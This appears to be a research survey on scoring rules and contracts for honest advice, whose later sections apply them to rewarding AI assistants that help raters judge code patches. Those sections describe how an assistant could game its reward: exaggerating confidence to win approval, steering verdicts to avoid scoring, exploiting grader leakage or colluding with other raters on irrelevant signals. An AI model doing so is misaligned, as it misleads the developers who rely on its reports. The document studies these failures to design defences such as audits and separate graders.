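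The deduction is enough for the mayor because the ceremony doesn't affect the weather. The mayor will find out whether it rained even after booking the hall, so there is always a result to score. The energy company will see a result only for the project it builds. Suppose an adviser gives solar a 50% chance of success and wind 25%, and has a private gain of 0.20 if the company builds wind. If the company deducts 0.20 from a Brier payment for wind, the adviser still prefers wind, expecting 0.81 from it and 0.75 from solar, because wind's failure is easier to predict. The company has to start with a payment that would work for an adviser with no stake in the decision. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, the adviser expects 0.25 from solar and, with the private gain, about 0.26 from wind. Deducting 0.20 for wind lowers the second figure to 0.06, so the adviser prefers solar.

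### When the principal doesn't know the adviser's interests

If the mayor knows only that the kickback is worth between 0.19 and 0.21, deducting 0.20 leaves an error of up to 0.01. The Brier penalty for a lie is the square of the misstatement, so even an error of 0.01 offsets the penalty for exaggerating by 10 points. A forecaster with a kickback of 0.21 who believes the chance of rain is 31% will therefore report 40%.

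The harm to the mayor is still limited. The forecaster lies only if their true belief is within 10 points of the mayor's threshold, where the park and the hall are almost equally good. At worst the mayor loses 1 on a ceremony worth 6 or 7. Quadrupling the Brier payments would halve both the largest exaggeration and the largest loss. Boutilier proves general bounds of this kind and notes that the principal needs strong penalties only near the forecasts at which its decision changes. Asking advisers to reveal their interests along with their forecasts looks less promising. Boutilier reports preliminary results with Sandholm suggesting that, in general, no payment can make advisers honest about both if the principal then takes the action that looks best.

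Some decisions have no single threshold. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes consider a city that spends more on flood barriers when its advisers think an extreme storm is more likely. Suppose the city spends $1 million for each percentage point of the forecast probability and pays its adviser $1 million times the Brier score. The city doesn't know that the adviser has ties to a construction company and will receive 0.1% of what it spends.

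The adviser gains $1,000 for each point added to the forecast, but exaggerating by d points reduces the adviser's pay for accuracy by $100 × d². The first point of exaggeration therefore costs the adviser $100 and the fifth costs $900, but the sixth would cost $1,100. The adviser does best by exaggerating by 5 points, which makes the city overspend by $5 million.

Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment scheme with a finite budget can rule out such distortions, unless the city ignores the forecasts. Under the scheme that minimizes it, the worst-case distortion is proportional to the advisers' total stake divided by the budget. Using more advisers also helps. If the city averaged ten forecasts and split the same payments among ten advisers, the one with the hidden stake would still exaggerate by 5 points, but the average would rise by only half a point and the city would overspend by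 $500,000.

The city can do better if the stake is a bribe, because it can make the bribe unprofitable for whoever pays it. A construction company that promises an adviser 0.1% of the city's spending must pay that on the whole amount, but profits only from the increase. Suppose honest advice would lead to spending of $30 million and the company makes a 10% profit on its work. With the original payments, the bribe raises spending by $5 million, which earns the company $500,000 and costs it about $35,000. If the city made its payments 20 times larger, the same bribe would raise spending by only $250,000, earning the company $25,000 and costing it about $30,000. Larger and smaller bribes would also cost the company more than they earned. But the city would have to pay a single adviser up to $20 million for this protection, or ten advisers up to $2 million between them.

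### Forecasters who can change the outcome

Payment for accuracy can also give the adviser a new stake in the outcome. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, give the example of a software company that asks its employees whether a product will ship on time. An employee who thinks the chance is 60% expects a Brier payment of 0.76 for saying so. The employee can earn 1 by sabotaging the release and forecasting a delay.

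Shi and colleagues call a payment rule principal-aligned if no forecaster can expect to earn more by taking an action that lowers the principal's expected utility. They prove that a proper scoring rule has this property exactly when an honest forecaster's expected payment depends only on the principal's expected utility and never falls as that utility rises. If g is the convex curve that links the two, m the forecast utility and y the utility that the principal obtains, then

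payment = g(m) + (y − m) × g′(m).

With g(m) = m²/2, the payment is m × y − m²/2, which is the simple price list for shares in the principal's project. The payments that stop an adviser from recommending a bad action therefore also stop a forecaster from causing a bad outcome. If a timely release counts as 1 and a delay as 0, the employee expects 0.18 from an honest forecast of 60% and nothing from sabotage.

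Shi and colleagues guarantee only that the payment adds no reason to cause harm. They don't model the effort that helpful work takes, so they can't say how hard the employee will try to ship on time. A principal-aligned scheme is also expensive with many forecasters, because the company must be ready to reward all of them when things go well. In an ordinary prediction market, most of the payments cancel out, but a trader who lowers the forecast then profits from a delay. If each of 100 employees must be able to gain at least $50 from an informed answer, the company needs $5,000 in the worst case, whereas $50 could be enough in a market. Boutilier reaches a similar conclusion about markets whose traders care about the principal's decision.

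A worker who forecasts their own finishing time has a subtler way to cheat. Someone who said eight days and could finish in five can look accurate by working slowly. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, describe scores that reward both an honest forecast and a prompt finish. If no task can take more than 10 days, one such score is

2 × (forecast) × (actual time) − (forecast)² − 20 × (actual time).

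Before the work starts, the worker's best forecast is the average time they expect to need. If they forecast eight days, finishing in five scores −84 and dragging the work out to eight scores −96, so they never have a reason to slow down. Adding a fixed bonus can make the scores positive. Under Bacon and colleagues' conditions, the worker and their manager also can't gain by agreeing to pad the forecast.

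### Honest but uninformed advice

*Incentive Contracts and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Clemen, 2002) treats a scoring rule as an employment contract. Strictly proper rules reward expertise as well as honesty, because an adviser who learns something useful can expect a better score, but the improvement may not be worth the effort. If the score is paid in pennies, honesty is still the best policy, but an adviser won't spend a month on research to earn a few pennies more.

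Suppose an adviser gives a solar plant a 50% chance of success. An $18,000 study would change this estimate to 80% or 20%, with equal probability. The study would raise the expected Brier score from 0.75 to 0.84, so the principal must pay at least $200,000 per unit of score to get it done. The adviser then expects to receive $168,000. The principal can subtract a fixed amount from the payment. If payments can't be negative, that amount is at most $72,000, so the principal still expects to pay $96,000 for the $18,000 study.

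A different scoring rule would be cheaper. Suppose the principal pays a fixed prize if the outcome that the adviser called more likely occurs. The study then raises the adviser's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so a $60,000 prize is enough to make the study worthwhile, and the principal expects to pay $48,000. This rule is cheaper because it concentrates its incentive at 50%, the adviser's forecast before the study. But, as with risk-averse advisers, the principal learns only whether the adviser's forecast is above or below 50%.

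To set the payment correctly, the principal must know roughly what research would reveal and what it would cost. Clemen finds that the principal needs substantial knowledge of the adviser's costs, and sees this as a reason to keep experts in-house instead of hiring consultants, presumably because an employer can learn an employee's costs. Chen and Yu consider a principal that knows only a range of possibilities for what the research might reveal. They look for the scoring rule that guarantees the adviser the largest gain from doing the research, whichever possibility is true.

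The right incentive may also change during the research. An analyst checking a company's accounts before a takeover might start by thinking there is a 50% chance of a serious problem. If each month's work has a 30% chance of uncovering a problem that exists, three months without a discovery lower the chance that there is one to about 26%. The analyst may then prefer to stop and call the company sound, even though the payment was large enough to justify the first month's work.

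Li and Libgober (*Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, 2023) ask whether the principal can get more research by letting the analyst report at any time and basing the rewards on when the report arrives. The principal can't see the analyst's work or findings, and has a prize of fixed value to award. Raising the rewards over time backfires because the analyst can stop working, wait, and claim the larger reward. Lowering them may encourage the analyst to continue in later months, but it also makes the whole search less attractive at the start.

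Li and Libgober prove that a single report at the end is enough if any discovery would settle the question or if only one type of discovery is possible. Both are true of the analyst in the example. A single report is also enough if finding nothing leaves the analyst's belief unchanged. Rewards that vary over time can help in a long search that might turn up inconclusive evidence in either direction. For example, a reassuring letter from the auditors might make the analyst even more confident that the company is sound without proving it.

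### Sharing profits when research costs are unknown

Clemen's principal knows a lot about the adviser's costs, but Oesterheld and Conitzer's minimum-regret contracts are for a principal that doesn't know what evidence the adviser could gather, what the evidence would cost, or whether the adviser gathered any. This principal learns only the adviser's report and the result of the project it then chooses.

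Regret is the profit the principal would have in an ideal case, after research costs, minus the profit it keeps after paying the adviser. In the ideal case, the principal knows everything the adviser knows, orders the best research, and reimburses exactly what it cost. Profits are measured relative to what the best project would be expected to earn without research. The aim is to minimize the largest possible regret.

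Suppose a study would raise expected profit by $1 million, and the company pays the adviser a fixed share of the profit. Two cases matter most. If the study is free, the company regrets giving away the adviser's share. If it costs the adviser slightly more than their share of the $1 million, the adviser doesn't do it, and the company regrets losing a study that would have paid for itself.

| Adviser's share | Regret if the study is free | Regret if it costs just too much for the adviser | Worst case |
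|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 80% | $800,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |

A share of one half is best, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other kind of payment does as well in the worst case. To keep regret within $500,000, the company can't pay more than $500,000 on average when the study is free. It also can't pay less, because the adviser would then refuse a study costing just under $500,000. The company doesn't know what the study costs, so the average payment must be exactly half of the $1 million, however risky the recommended project is. As before, this requires a payment that rises in a straight line with profit.

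In most cases the regret is smaller than the bound. If the study costs $300,000, the adviser does it and the company keeps $500,000, compared with an ideal of $700,000. But the adviser may choose a worse study. Suppose another study costs $150,000 and raises expected profit by $800,000. The better study would leave the adviser with $200,000 and the cheaper one with $250,000, so the adviser chooses the cheaper one and the company keeps only $400,000.

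The guarantee gets worse with more advisers. The best contract for n advisers gives each of them 1/(n + 1) of the profit, so two advisers get a third each and the company's regret can reach two thirds of the expected profit. The company has to pay everyone because it doesn't know who can find something useful. The bound also assumes the advisers settle on the equilibrium that is best for the company. There may be another equilibrium in which nobody does research because each adviser's evidence is useless without the others'.

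If two advisers can gather the same evidence at the same price, and missing any necessary piece makes the rest worthless, the best shares are 40% and 20%. These shares lower the worst regret from 67% to 60%. The shares are unequal, even though the advisers are identical, to balance three cases. If research is free, the company gives away 60% of the profit. If one piece of evidence is enough and costs just over 40% of the profit, neither adviser gathers it, and the company loses the remaining 60%. If the company needs two pieces that each cost just over 20%, the second adviser won't gather one, and the company again loses 60%.

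A company that knows research costs little can offer the adviser much less than half the profit. If the best study costs at most 1% of the profit it would bring, a 10% share guarantees the company at least 81% of that profit. This follows from a bound that Oesterheld and Conitzer extend from earlier work by Chassang and Carroll.

Competition can also reduce the payment, even if the principal doesn't know the experts' costs. Braverman and Oshri (2014), in *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, combine scoring rules with an auction among experts who start with the same public information about an event. The best expert does the research, and the principal does as well as if it had the second-best expert in-house. If the best expert's research is worth $700,000 after costs and the second-best's $600,000, the principal gets $600,000. But if only one expert is suitable, there is no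 second-best expert to set the price.

### Getting the right research at an acceptable price

Unlike a fixed share, shares sold at rising prices reward the adviser for an accurate forecast. But the rising prices can also lead the adviser to study irrelevant evidence. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, fixed shares are the only payments that reward an honest recommendation without sometimes making irrelevant evidence more attractive than evidence that could change the decision.

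For example, suppose the company and the adviser both expect a utility of 0.6 from solar and 0.4 from wind. A wind survey would show whether the utility of wind is 0.7 or 0.1, which are equally likely. If it is 0.7, the company would switch to wind, so the survey raises the company's expected utility from 0.60 to 0.65. A study of electricity prices would raise or lower both utilities by 0.3. Solar would remain the better choice either way, so this study has no value to the company.

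| Payment | Adviser's gain from the wind survey | Adviser's gain from the price study | Expected payment after the wind survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares at rising prices | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.21 |
| Fixed 30% share | 0.015 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fixed 65% share | 0.033 | 0 | 0.42 |

If each study costs 0.03, an adviser who can do only one will choose the price study under rising prices, because it allows a sharper forecast of solar's profits. A 30% share costs the company about as much as rising prices do, but it doesn't cover the cost of the wind survey. A 65% share covers that cost and gives the adviser no reason to study prices, but it doubles the payment and doesn't get the company a reliable forecast.

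The company could recover most of the money by selling the adviser the 65% share for 0.39, its value without any research. The adviser would still gain 0.033 from the wind survey, and the company's expected utility, after all payments, would rise from 0.60 to about 0.62. But if the plant can only succeed or fail, the adviser would lose the whole 0.39 in the 35% of cases where the plant failed. An adviser who can't afford that loss would have to get the share for nothing, and the company would then be paying 0.42 for a survey worth 0.05 to it.

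## What do these results imply for rewarding an AI by its rater's verdict?

Developers train many AI systems on the verdicts of raters, who are people or models that judge the systems' outputs. When the outputs are hard to judge, the rater may get help from another AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for example, an assistant gave human raters search results and quotations from websites to help them judge whether sentences were factually correct. A developer who wants to train the assistant too needs a reward for it, and the rater's verdict is an easy one to use.

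Suppose an assistant helps a rater decide whether to accept a code patch, which is a proposed change to a program. The developer is the principal, the assistant is the adviser, the verdict is the action, and the outcome is whether the patch works. The assistant's report might be a probability that the patch works, such as 80%, or a page of argument from which the rater estimates that probability.

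Most of the theorems about decision scoring rules concern paid experts, so applying them to a rater's assistant is an inference that holds only as far as the two cases match. One difference is that a reward in training isn't quite a payment. The theorems identify the report with the highest expected reward, but training may not find it. Some of Wang and Pfeiffer's learning programs kept reporting truthfully only because they had not found a false report that would have earned a higher reward.

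How well the developer can reward the assistant depends mainly on when the truth about a patch becomes known. This may happen whatever the verdict, only after the patch is accepted, or never.

### When the truth comes out either way

A developer can train the assistant on old patches with known faults, or run hidden tests on every new patch. Either way, the developer learns whether the patch works whatever the verdict is, so the problem of the unobserved option disappears. The developer can then ask for the probability that the patch works and reward the answer with the Brier rule, as it would a weather forecast.

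Suppose the developer instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the rater accepts any patch whose stated chance of working is above 50%. An assistant that believes a patch has a 70% chance of working expects 0.7 if the rater accepts it and 0.3 if the rater rejects it, so it can't do better than saying 70%. But it would also expect 0.7 if it said 95%, so the reward is proper but not strictly proper.

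*Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025) shows that, in any decision problem, a forecast's score is proper if it equals the payoff from taking the best action according to that forecast. An honest forecast leads to the action that is best given the forecaster's beliefs, and a false one leads to the same action or one that is no better. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) notes that when there are only two actions, every forecast on the same side of a threshold gets the same score.

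A developer who needs only the verdict may not mind this, but the verdict more likely to be correct isn't always the better one. Suppose the developer loses 5 by accepting a faulty patch and 1 by rejecting a working one. For a patch with a 70% chance of working, the two verdicts compare as follows.

| Verdict | Chance that it is correct | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 70% | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |
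| Reject | 30% | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |

Paying the rater for accuracy favors acceptance, even though rejection costs the developer less than half as much. If p is the chance that the patch works, the rater should accept it only when 5 × (1 − p) < p, which means p must be above 5/6, or about 83%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the general formula, in which threshold / (1 − threshold) equals the cost of accepting a bad patch divided by the cost of rejecting a good one.

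The problem remains even when the rater is careful. If the rater accepts only patches with a stated chance of being good above 5/6 (about 83%), an assistant rewarded for correct verdicts will claim 90% for a patch it believes has a 70% chance. This raises the assistant's expected reward from 0.3 to 0.7 and the developer's expected loss from 0.7 to 1.5. The reward has to match the developer's utility instead, with a penalty of 5 for a false acceptance and 1 for a false rejection. By Wu's result, that reward is proper for a rater who uses the 5/6 threshold.

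### Getting an exact probability

The developer can make the reward strictly proper by varying the costs of the two errors. A fault in a payment system does more harm than one in a help page, so different patches call for different thresholds. Suppose a false acceptance costs c and a false rejection costs 1 − c, where c is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the rater accepts if the stated chance is at least c. If the assistant states p, its average penalty is

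(1 − p)²/2 if the patch works, and p²/2 if it doesn't.

This is half the Brier penalty. An assistant that says 95% instead of 70% now causes a wrong verdict whenever the threshold lies between the two, and it loses about 0.03 on average. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), nearly every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of these threshold penalties. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score puts much more weight on those near 0 and 1.

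The method works only if the assistant doesn't know the threshold when it reports. If it can tell that a patch belongs to a help page, it only needs to put its number on the right side of that page's threshold.

A simpler solution is to add a Brier score for the stated probability to the reward based on the developer's utility. An honest report is a best report under the utility part and the only best report under the Brier part, so it is the only best report under their sum. The Brier part can have any positive weight without distorting the verdict, because the patch is equally easy to predict whichever verdict the rater gives. Damani and colleagues, by contrast, need a large enough bonus for correct answers because their language models forecast the correctness of answers they chose themselves.

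### When the rater misreads the report

Suppose the rater no longer takes the assistant's numbers at face value, but subtracts ten percentage points from whatever it reports. The assistant estimates that a patch has a 90% chance of working, so accepting it has an expected cost of 0.5 and rejecting it 0.9. If the assistant reports 90%, the rater treats this as 80% and rejects the patch, but if it reports 95%, the rater treats this as 85% and accepts. An assistant rewarded by the developer's utility therefore does best by exaggerating.

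The exaggeration helps this rater, but it would mislead a rater who takes the numbers literally. If the assistant has learned to add ten points to every estimate, it will say 90% for a patch with an 80% chance of working, and that rater will wrongly accept it.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately introduced this kind of distortion. They modelled how people revise their answers after seeing advice, then used the model to choose how confident the advice should look. They found that overstated confidence improved people's final answers. They acknowledge that such advice can mislead its users and don't recommend the method for practical use.

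The same issue affects rewards based on what the rater comes to believe. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, train a language model to write passages that help a reader answer a related question. The reader states a probability for each possible answer, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct one. The correct answer comes from an existing set of questions, so it doesn't depend on the passage and is known whatever the reader believes. The researchers would have preferred to train on the results of users' real decisions, but found it too hard to trace what a user learned from a passage through to a decision and its payoff.

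Their reward is strictly proper for the reader's forecast, so if the reader discounts every claim by ten points, the passage that earns the most makes every claim sound ten points more certain. A developer who wants the assistant's own statements to be accurate has to score those statements directly and correct the rater's misreading separately, for instance by showing raters how often past claims of 90% were true.

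### When only accepted patches reveal the truth

A rejected patch usually never runs, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. The standard example is a lender that sees repayment outcomes only for the people it lends to.

Suppose the developer gives the assistant a Brier penalty for each accepted patch and ignores the rejected ones. The rater accepts a patch if the assistant says it has at least a 5/6 chance of working. For a patch with a 95% chance of working, an honest assistant expects a penalty of 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. If it understates the chance and gets the patch rejected, it receives no penalty. The assistant therefore does best by getting every patch rejected unless it is certain the patch works. Its forecasts for the accepted patches will look excellent, but the developer will get very few of them.

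Replacing the penalty with the usual Brier reward, which is 1 minus the penalty, causes the opposite problem, because the assistant now does best by getting every patch accepted. Even for a patch it knows is faulty, it can claim 5/6 and receive 1 − 25/36, or about 0.31, whereas a rejection would give it nothing. Adding a constant to every score did not affect honesty when the adviser was forecasting rain, but here the assistant receives the constant only if the patch is accepted, which rewards acceptance.

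The developer can restore the right choice by giving the assistant a reward of 1 for an accepted patch that works, 0 for an accepted patch that is faulty, and 5/6 for any rejected patch. The assistant then expects a reward of p from acceptance and 5/6 from rejection, so it favors acceptance exactly when p is above 5/6.

This works even though the developer never learns which rejections were mistakes. To see why, we can start from the developer's own payoffs and change them in two steps.

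| | Works, accepted | Faulty, accepted | Works, rejected | Faulty, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's payoff | 0 | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| After adding 1 whenever the patch works | 1 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| After adding 5 and dividing by 6 | 1 | 0 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Adding 1 to the payoff whenever the patch works can't change which verdict is better, because the verdict doesn't affect whether the patch works. But it makes the payoff for rejection the same for working and faulty patches, so the developer can reward a rejection without knowing whether the rejected patch works.

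This trick can remove the unknown result from only one verdict. Suppose the rater could also send a patch back to its author, and the developer never observed that result either. Which of these two verdicts is better might depend on whether the patch was nearly right, and no payment could reflect that.

The developer can also get honest forecasts for the accepted patches. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's terms, rejection is an action with a certain utility of 5/6, and the assistant can buy shares in the result at rising prices. If the assistant forecasts m for an accepted patch, its reward is m − m²/2 if the patch works and −m²/2 if it doesn't. The reward for a rejection is 25/72, or about 0.35. An honest assistant's expected reward is 0.45 for accepting a patch with a 95% chance of working and 0.245 for accepting one with a 70% chance, so it recommends accepting only the first. It still has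 no reason to distinguish a rejected patch with a 10% chance from one with an 80% chance.

The reward for a rejection has to reflect how much more harm it does to accept a bad patch than to reject a good one. If the reward were 1/2 instead of 5/6, the assistant would favor accepting any patch with more than a 50% chance of being good. Rewarding rejections is also risky if the assistant can affect how many patches arrive, because it would earn 5/6 for each worthless patch it rejected. Subtracting 5/6 from all three rewards avoids this. The assistant then gains 1/6 for accepting a good patch, loses 5/6 for accepting a bad one, and gets nothing for a rejection.

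### Learning from accepted patches alone

Even an assistant with the right incentives may form wrong beliefs if it learns only from accepted patches. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that one round of retraining this way can move a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow.

A lending example illustrates the very simple model in their proof. One applicant in ten belongs to group A and the rest to group B, and everyone in both groups would repay. The model's estimates of the chance of repayment for the two groups must add up to 100%, and its estimate for A can't be below 50%. If it were trained on results for everybody, it would do best to estimate 50% for both. But if the model starts out favoring A, the lender lends only to A. Those applicants all repay, so retraining pushes the estimate for A as high as possible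 and the estimate for B as low as possible. The lender becomes more and more confident in a model that is badly wrong about nine applicants in ten.

The model is artificial, but an assistant could go wrong in the same way about a programming language if the rater always rejects patches written in it. Valdrighi and colleagues propose using whatever is known about the rejected cases. If the developer knows that such patches work between 20% and 60% of the time, the training procedure can guard against the worst possibility within that range. Under their conditions, the error from one round of retraining then has an upper limit, which shrinks as the range narrows or as more cases are accepted. If the developer knows nothing about the rejected cases, the range runs from 0 to 100% and the limit may not help much.

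### Auditing rejected patches

A developer can often test a rejected patch on an isolated machine or give it to an expert, whereas the energy company can't test a wind plant without building it.

Suppose the developer sees the result of every accepted patch and audits a random 5% of the rejected ones. With these audits alone, the assistant still gains from rejection. For a patch with a 90% chance of working, an honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09 if the rater accepts the patch but only 0.0045 if the rater rejects it, because the developer probably won't check a rejected patch. Dividing each audited score by the 5% chance of an audit, as in a decision market with random choice, makes the expected penalty 0.09 either way.

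Alternatively, the developer can audit the same share of all patches, accepted or not, and give a flat reward for the rest. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies this design for courses in which students grade one another's work. A teaching assistant also grades a random sample of the work, and the students who graded that sample get a larger reward if they agree with the teaching assistant. Because the verdict doesn't affect the chance of an audit, the developer doesn't need to scale the rewards.

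Each design has a drawback. With uniform audits, a lie about any patch lowers the assistant's reward by only a twentieth as much on average as it would if the developer checked every patch, and the developer ignores what it learns from accepted patches without an audit. Scaling keeps the full incentive but makes the rewards for rejected patches very noisy. For a rejected patch with a 70% chance, the scaled penalty has about 45 times the variance it would have if every patch were checked, so the developer would need about 45 times as many such patches to measure the average reward equally well. The main objection to rare, large payments for a human adviser was risk, but for an AI in training it may be the amount of data needed.

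Uniform audits seem better if deployment and the audit reveal different things. A fault may take a year to appear in use, whereas an expert might find it in an hour or miss it altogether. If accepted patches were scored by deployment and rejected ones by experts, an assistant could gain by steering each patch towards the more lenient test.

### When the verdict is the only evidence

Often nobody checks whether the patch works, and the developer treats the rater's verdict as the truth. Suppose the assistant recommends a verdict and earns 1 if the rater agrees and 0 otherwise. The rater has no evidence except the assistant's argument, and agrees with 95% of its arguments for acceptance and 80% of its arguments for rejection. The assistant's expected reward is 0.95 if it argues for acceptance and 0.80 if it argues for rejection, whether or not the patch works.

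Changing the payment formula doesn't help if the payment still depends only on the report and the verdict. An assistant that thinks the patch works and one that thinks it doesn't would expect the same payment from any given report, so they can't both strictly prefer to tell the truth. Two advisers who disagreed only about the wind plant couldn't both strictly prefer it either, for the same reason.

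Raters usually have some evidence of their own, which helps. Suppose the rater agrees with an argument for acceptance 95% of the time if the patch works and 50% if it doesn't, and with an argument for rejection 60% of the time if the patch works and 90% if it doesn't. The assistant then does best by arguing for acceptance whenever it gives the patch more than about a 53% chance of working. Its recommendations now depend on how likely it thinks the patch is to work, but the threshold comes from how easily the rater can be persuaded, and the developer needed a threshold of 83%.

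If the developer asks for a forecast of the verdict instead, the assistant can improve its score by influencing the verdict, like the analyst who forecast a bank run. In an example from Della Penna, an honest forecast of a 50% chance of a favorable verdict has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If announcing 70% raises that chance to 70%, the expected penalty falls to 0.21.

### Keeping the advice out of its own grade

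Della Penna's answer, published in July 2026, is called settlement factorization. The assistant's advice may influence the decision, but it must not determine the grade that decides the assistant's reward. In the patch example, the process would go like this:

1. The developer turns the assistant's report into an official record of its claims and evidence, leaving out merely persuasive language.
2. The rater reads the record and accepts or rejects the patch.
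3. A separate grader, who may know the verdict and the results of hidden tests but hasn't seen the assistant's report, judges whether the patch works.
4. The assistant's reward depends on its recorded advice and the separate grade.

Using two prompts or two copies of a model isn't enough to separate the grader from the assistant. The grader might still receive a summary that the assistant wrote, or apply a standard that the assistant's report helped to set. Della Penna also cites evidence that language models favor text they generated, so a grader built on the same model may lean towards the assistant's view without being told what it was.

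Some influence will probably remain, and Della Penna works out how much an honest incentive can withstand. Honest advice is sure to remain the best choice if

m > D + 2Lε.

Here m is the honesty margin, the smallest amount by which the expected payment for honest advice exceeds that for dishonest advice when an ideal, fully separate grader sets the grade. D is the adviser's stake, the most it could gain outside the payment by changing the decision. L measures how much depends on the grade, and can be taken as the gap between the highest and lowest possible payments. ε is the leakage, which for a pass-or-fail grade is the largest possible difference between the actual grader's chance of giving a pass and the ideal grader's.

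The leakage counts twice because the actual grader may be too harsh on honest advice and too generous to dishonest advice. Suppose the assistant earns 1 if the grade matches its recommendation and 0 otherwise, so L is 1. Its evidence always leaves it 95% sure whether a patch works, and the ideal grader is always right. Honest advice then earns 0.95 on average and dishonest advice 0.05, so m is 0.9. The assistant also gains 0.2 from some decisions, perhaps because it wrote the patch and earns a separate reward when the rater accepts it. The table shows what it expects in the worst case.

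| Leakage | Honest advice | False advice, including the stake of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

With a leakage of 0.2, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is below 0.9, so the assistant stays honest. With a leakage of 0.4, it is 1.0, which is above 0.9, so lying can increase the assistant's reward.

This can happen without the assistant manipulating the grader. Suppose a patch is equally likely to work or fail, and the grader passes 70% of such patches whatever the assistant says. Calling the patch good then earns 0.7, and calling it bad earns 0.3. The 0.4 difference is the full 2Lε for a leakage of 0.2, and it comes entirely from the grader's bias. An assistant trained on these grades would learn the same bias.

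The condition is most useful when the assistant chooses from a short list of recommendations. If it can state any probability, very small lies barely reduce its expected reward, so the smallest margin is zero. In that case, the developer can restrict the condition to lies above a certain size.

### Money, audits and panels

Larger rewards can outweigh a stake, but they can't make up for a badly compromised grader. Multiplying every payment by the same number scales up both the honesty margin, m, and the possible gain from misleading the grader, L, but doesn't change the stake, D. With a leakage of 0.4, honest advice is safe once the payments are more than twice as large. With a leakage of 0.5, the possible gain from misleading the grader is 1 for every 0.9 of honesty margin, so larger payments only make lying more profitable.

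Random audits still work there. If the developer uses the ideal grader for a random share a of the patches, the leakage falls to (1 − a)ε, and honesty is safe if

a > 1 − (m − D)/(2Lε).

With a leakage of 0.5, the developer has to audit more than 30% of patches, and with a leakage of 0.4, more than 12.5%. The assistant's report must not affect which patches the developer audits, or the assistant could lie only about patches the developer is unlikely to audit.

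To use these formulas, the developer has to know how large the leakage is. It can test for leakage by showing the grader different versions of the same report, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing how much the grades change. Della Penna warns that such tests can reveal leakage but can't show that it is small, because an untested report might have a larger effect. A firm limit has to come from how the system is built. For example, adding random noise to the grading can limit how much any single report changes the odds of a grade, though it also makes the grades less informative.

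Even with separation, the grader can be wrong. If the ideal grader misses subtle faults, an assistant has no incentive to report them. If only accepted patches are graded, the assistant may still steer the verdict, so the developer also needs one of the remedies for unobserved options.

When no trusted grader is available, the developer might use a panel of assistants. Suppose eleven assistants each have independent evidence that is right 70% of the time, and the majority decides. If the developer rewards all of them according to the panel's verdict, one assistant's report changes that verdict only when the other ten split evenly, which happens about 10% of the time. With 51 assistants, an even split among the others happens about once in 700 patches, so each assistant has almost no reason to be honest. Della Penna proposes comparing each report with the majority of the others instead. With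 eleven assistants, an honest report then matches about 66% of the time and a false one 34%, provided the others are honest, and the gap widens slightly as the panel grows.

But the assistants could do even better by agreeing on something irrelevant. If they all approve short patches and reject long ones, they match every time without examining the code. Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness is unavoidable for a broad class of payments based only on the raters' reports. Raters can always have some easy-to-observe shared signal, such as the length or formatting of an essay, and the payment formula can't separate it from the information the principal wants.

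Trusted checks solve this, and Gao and colleagues find that they work better without the payments for agreement. Suppose examining a patch costs each assistant 0.02, length is unrelated to quality, and a trusted reviewer who is always right checks some of the patches. Assistants that examine a patch and report honestly match the reviewer 70% of the time, while those that judge by length match 50% of the time. If the developer pays for agreement with the panel on the unchecked patches, it must have about two thirds of all patches checked before the assistants earn more from honest work than from all judging by length. If it pays a flat amount for the unchecked patches, checking just over 10% of all patches is enough.

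## What have experiments with AI advisers and assisted raters found?

The most direct way to test a reward for a rater's assistant would be to train the assistant on whether the rater it helped reached the correct verdict. Band and colleagues came close when they rewarded a language model for the accuracy of its readers' forecasts. The other experiments each test only part of this setup. Some reward a model according to the truth but have no rater. One trains models on a judge's verdicts, right or wrong. The rest don't train an assistant on verdicts and only measure how a given kind of help or selection changes the results.

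### When high confidence wins approval

An AI system that must state its confidence before acting may gain by exaggerating if high confidence gets it permission to act. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to change a program without asking if it reports at least 80% confidence that the change is correct. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyze systems that earn a proper score for their stated confidence and an extra reward whenever they win approval.

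Suppose the change has a 70% chance of being correct, and the agent's score is the Brier rule with a weight of 1. Reporting 80% instead of 70% lowers the expected score by (0.80 − 0.70)², or 0.01, but wins approval, so the agent gains by exaggerating whenever approval is worth more than 0.01 to it. If approval is worth 0.04, the agent gains by exaggerating for any change with more than a 60% chance of being correct, and if approval is worth 0.25, for any change with more than a 30% chance.

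The agent gains from approval, just as the weather forecaster gains from the banquet hall's kickback. Boutilier's mayor could deduct the kickback from the forecaster's pay, but Lovén and colleagues assume that the principal can't take back the agent's gain. They prove that if some of the most useful actions deserve less confidence than approval requires, the agent can't always take the most useful action, report its exact confidence and win approval. An honest agent can accept some refusals or stick to safer actions that deserve high confidence. An agent that insists on both the most useful action and approval has to exaggerate its confidence.

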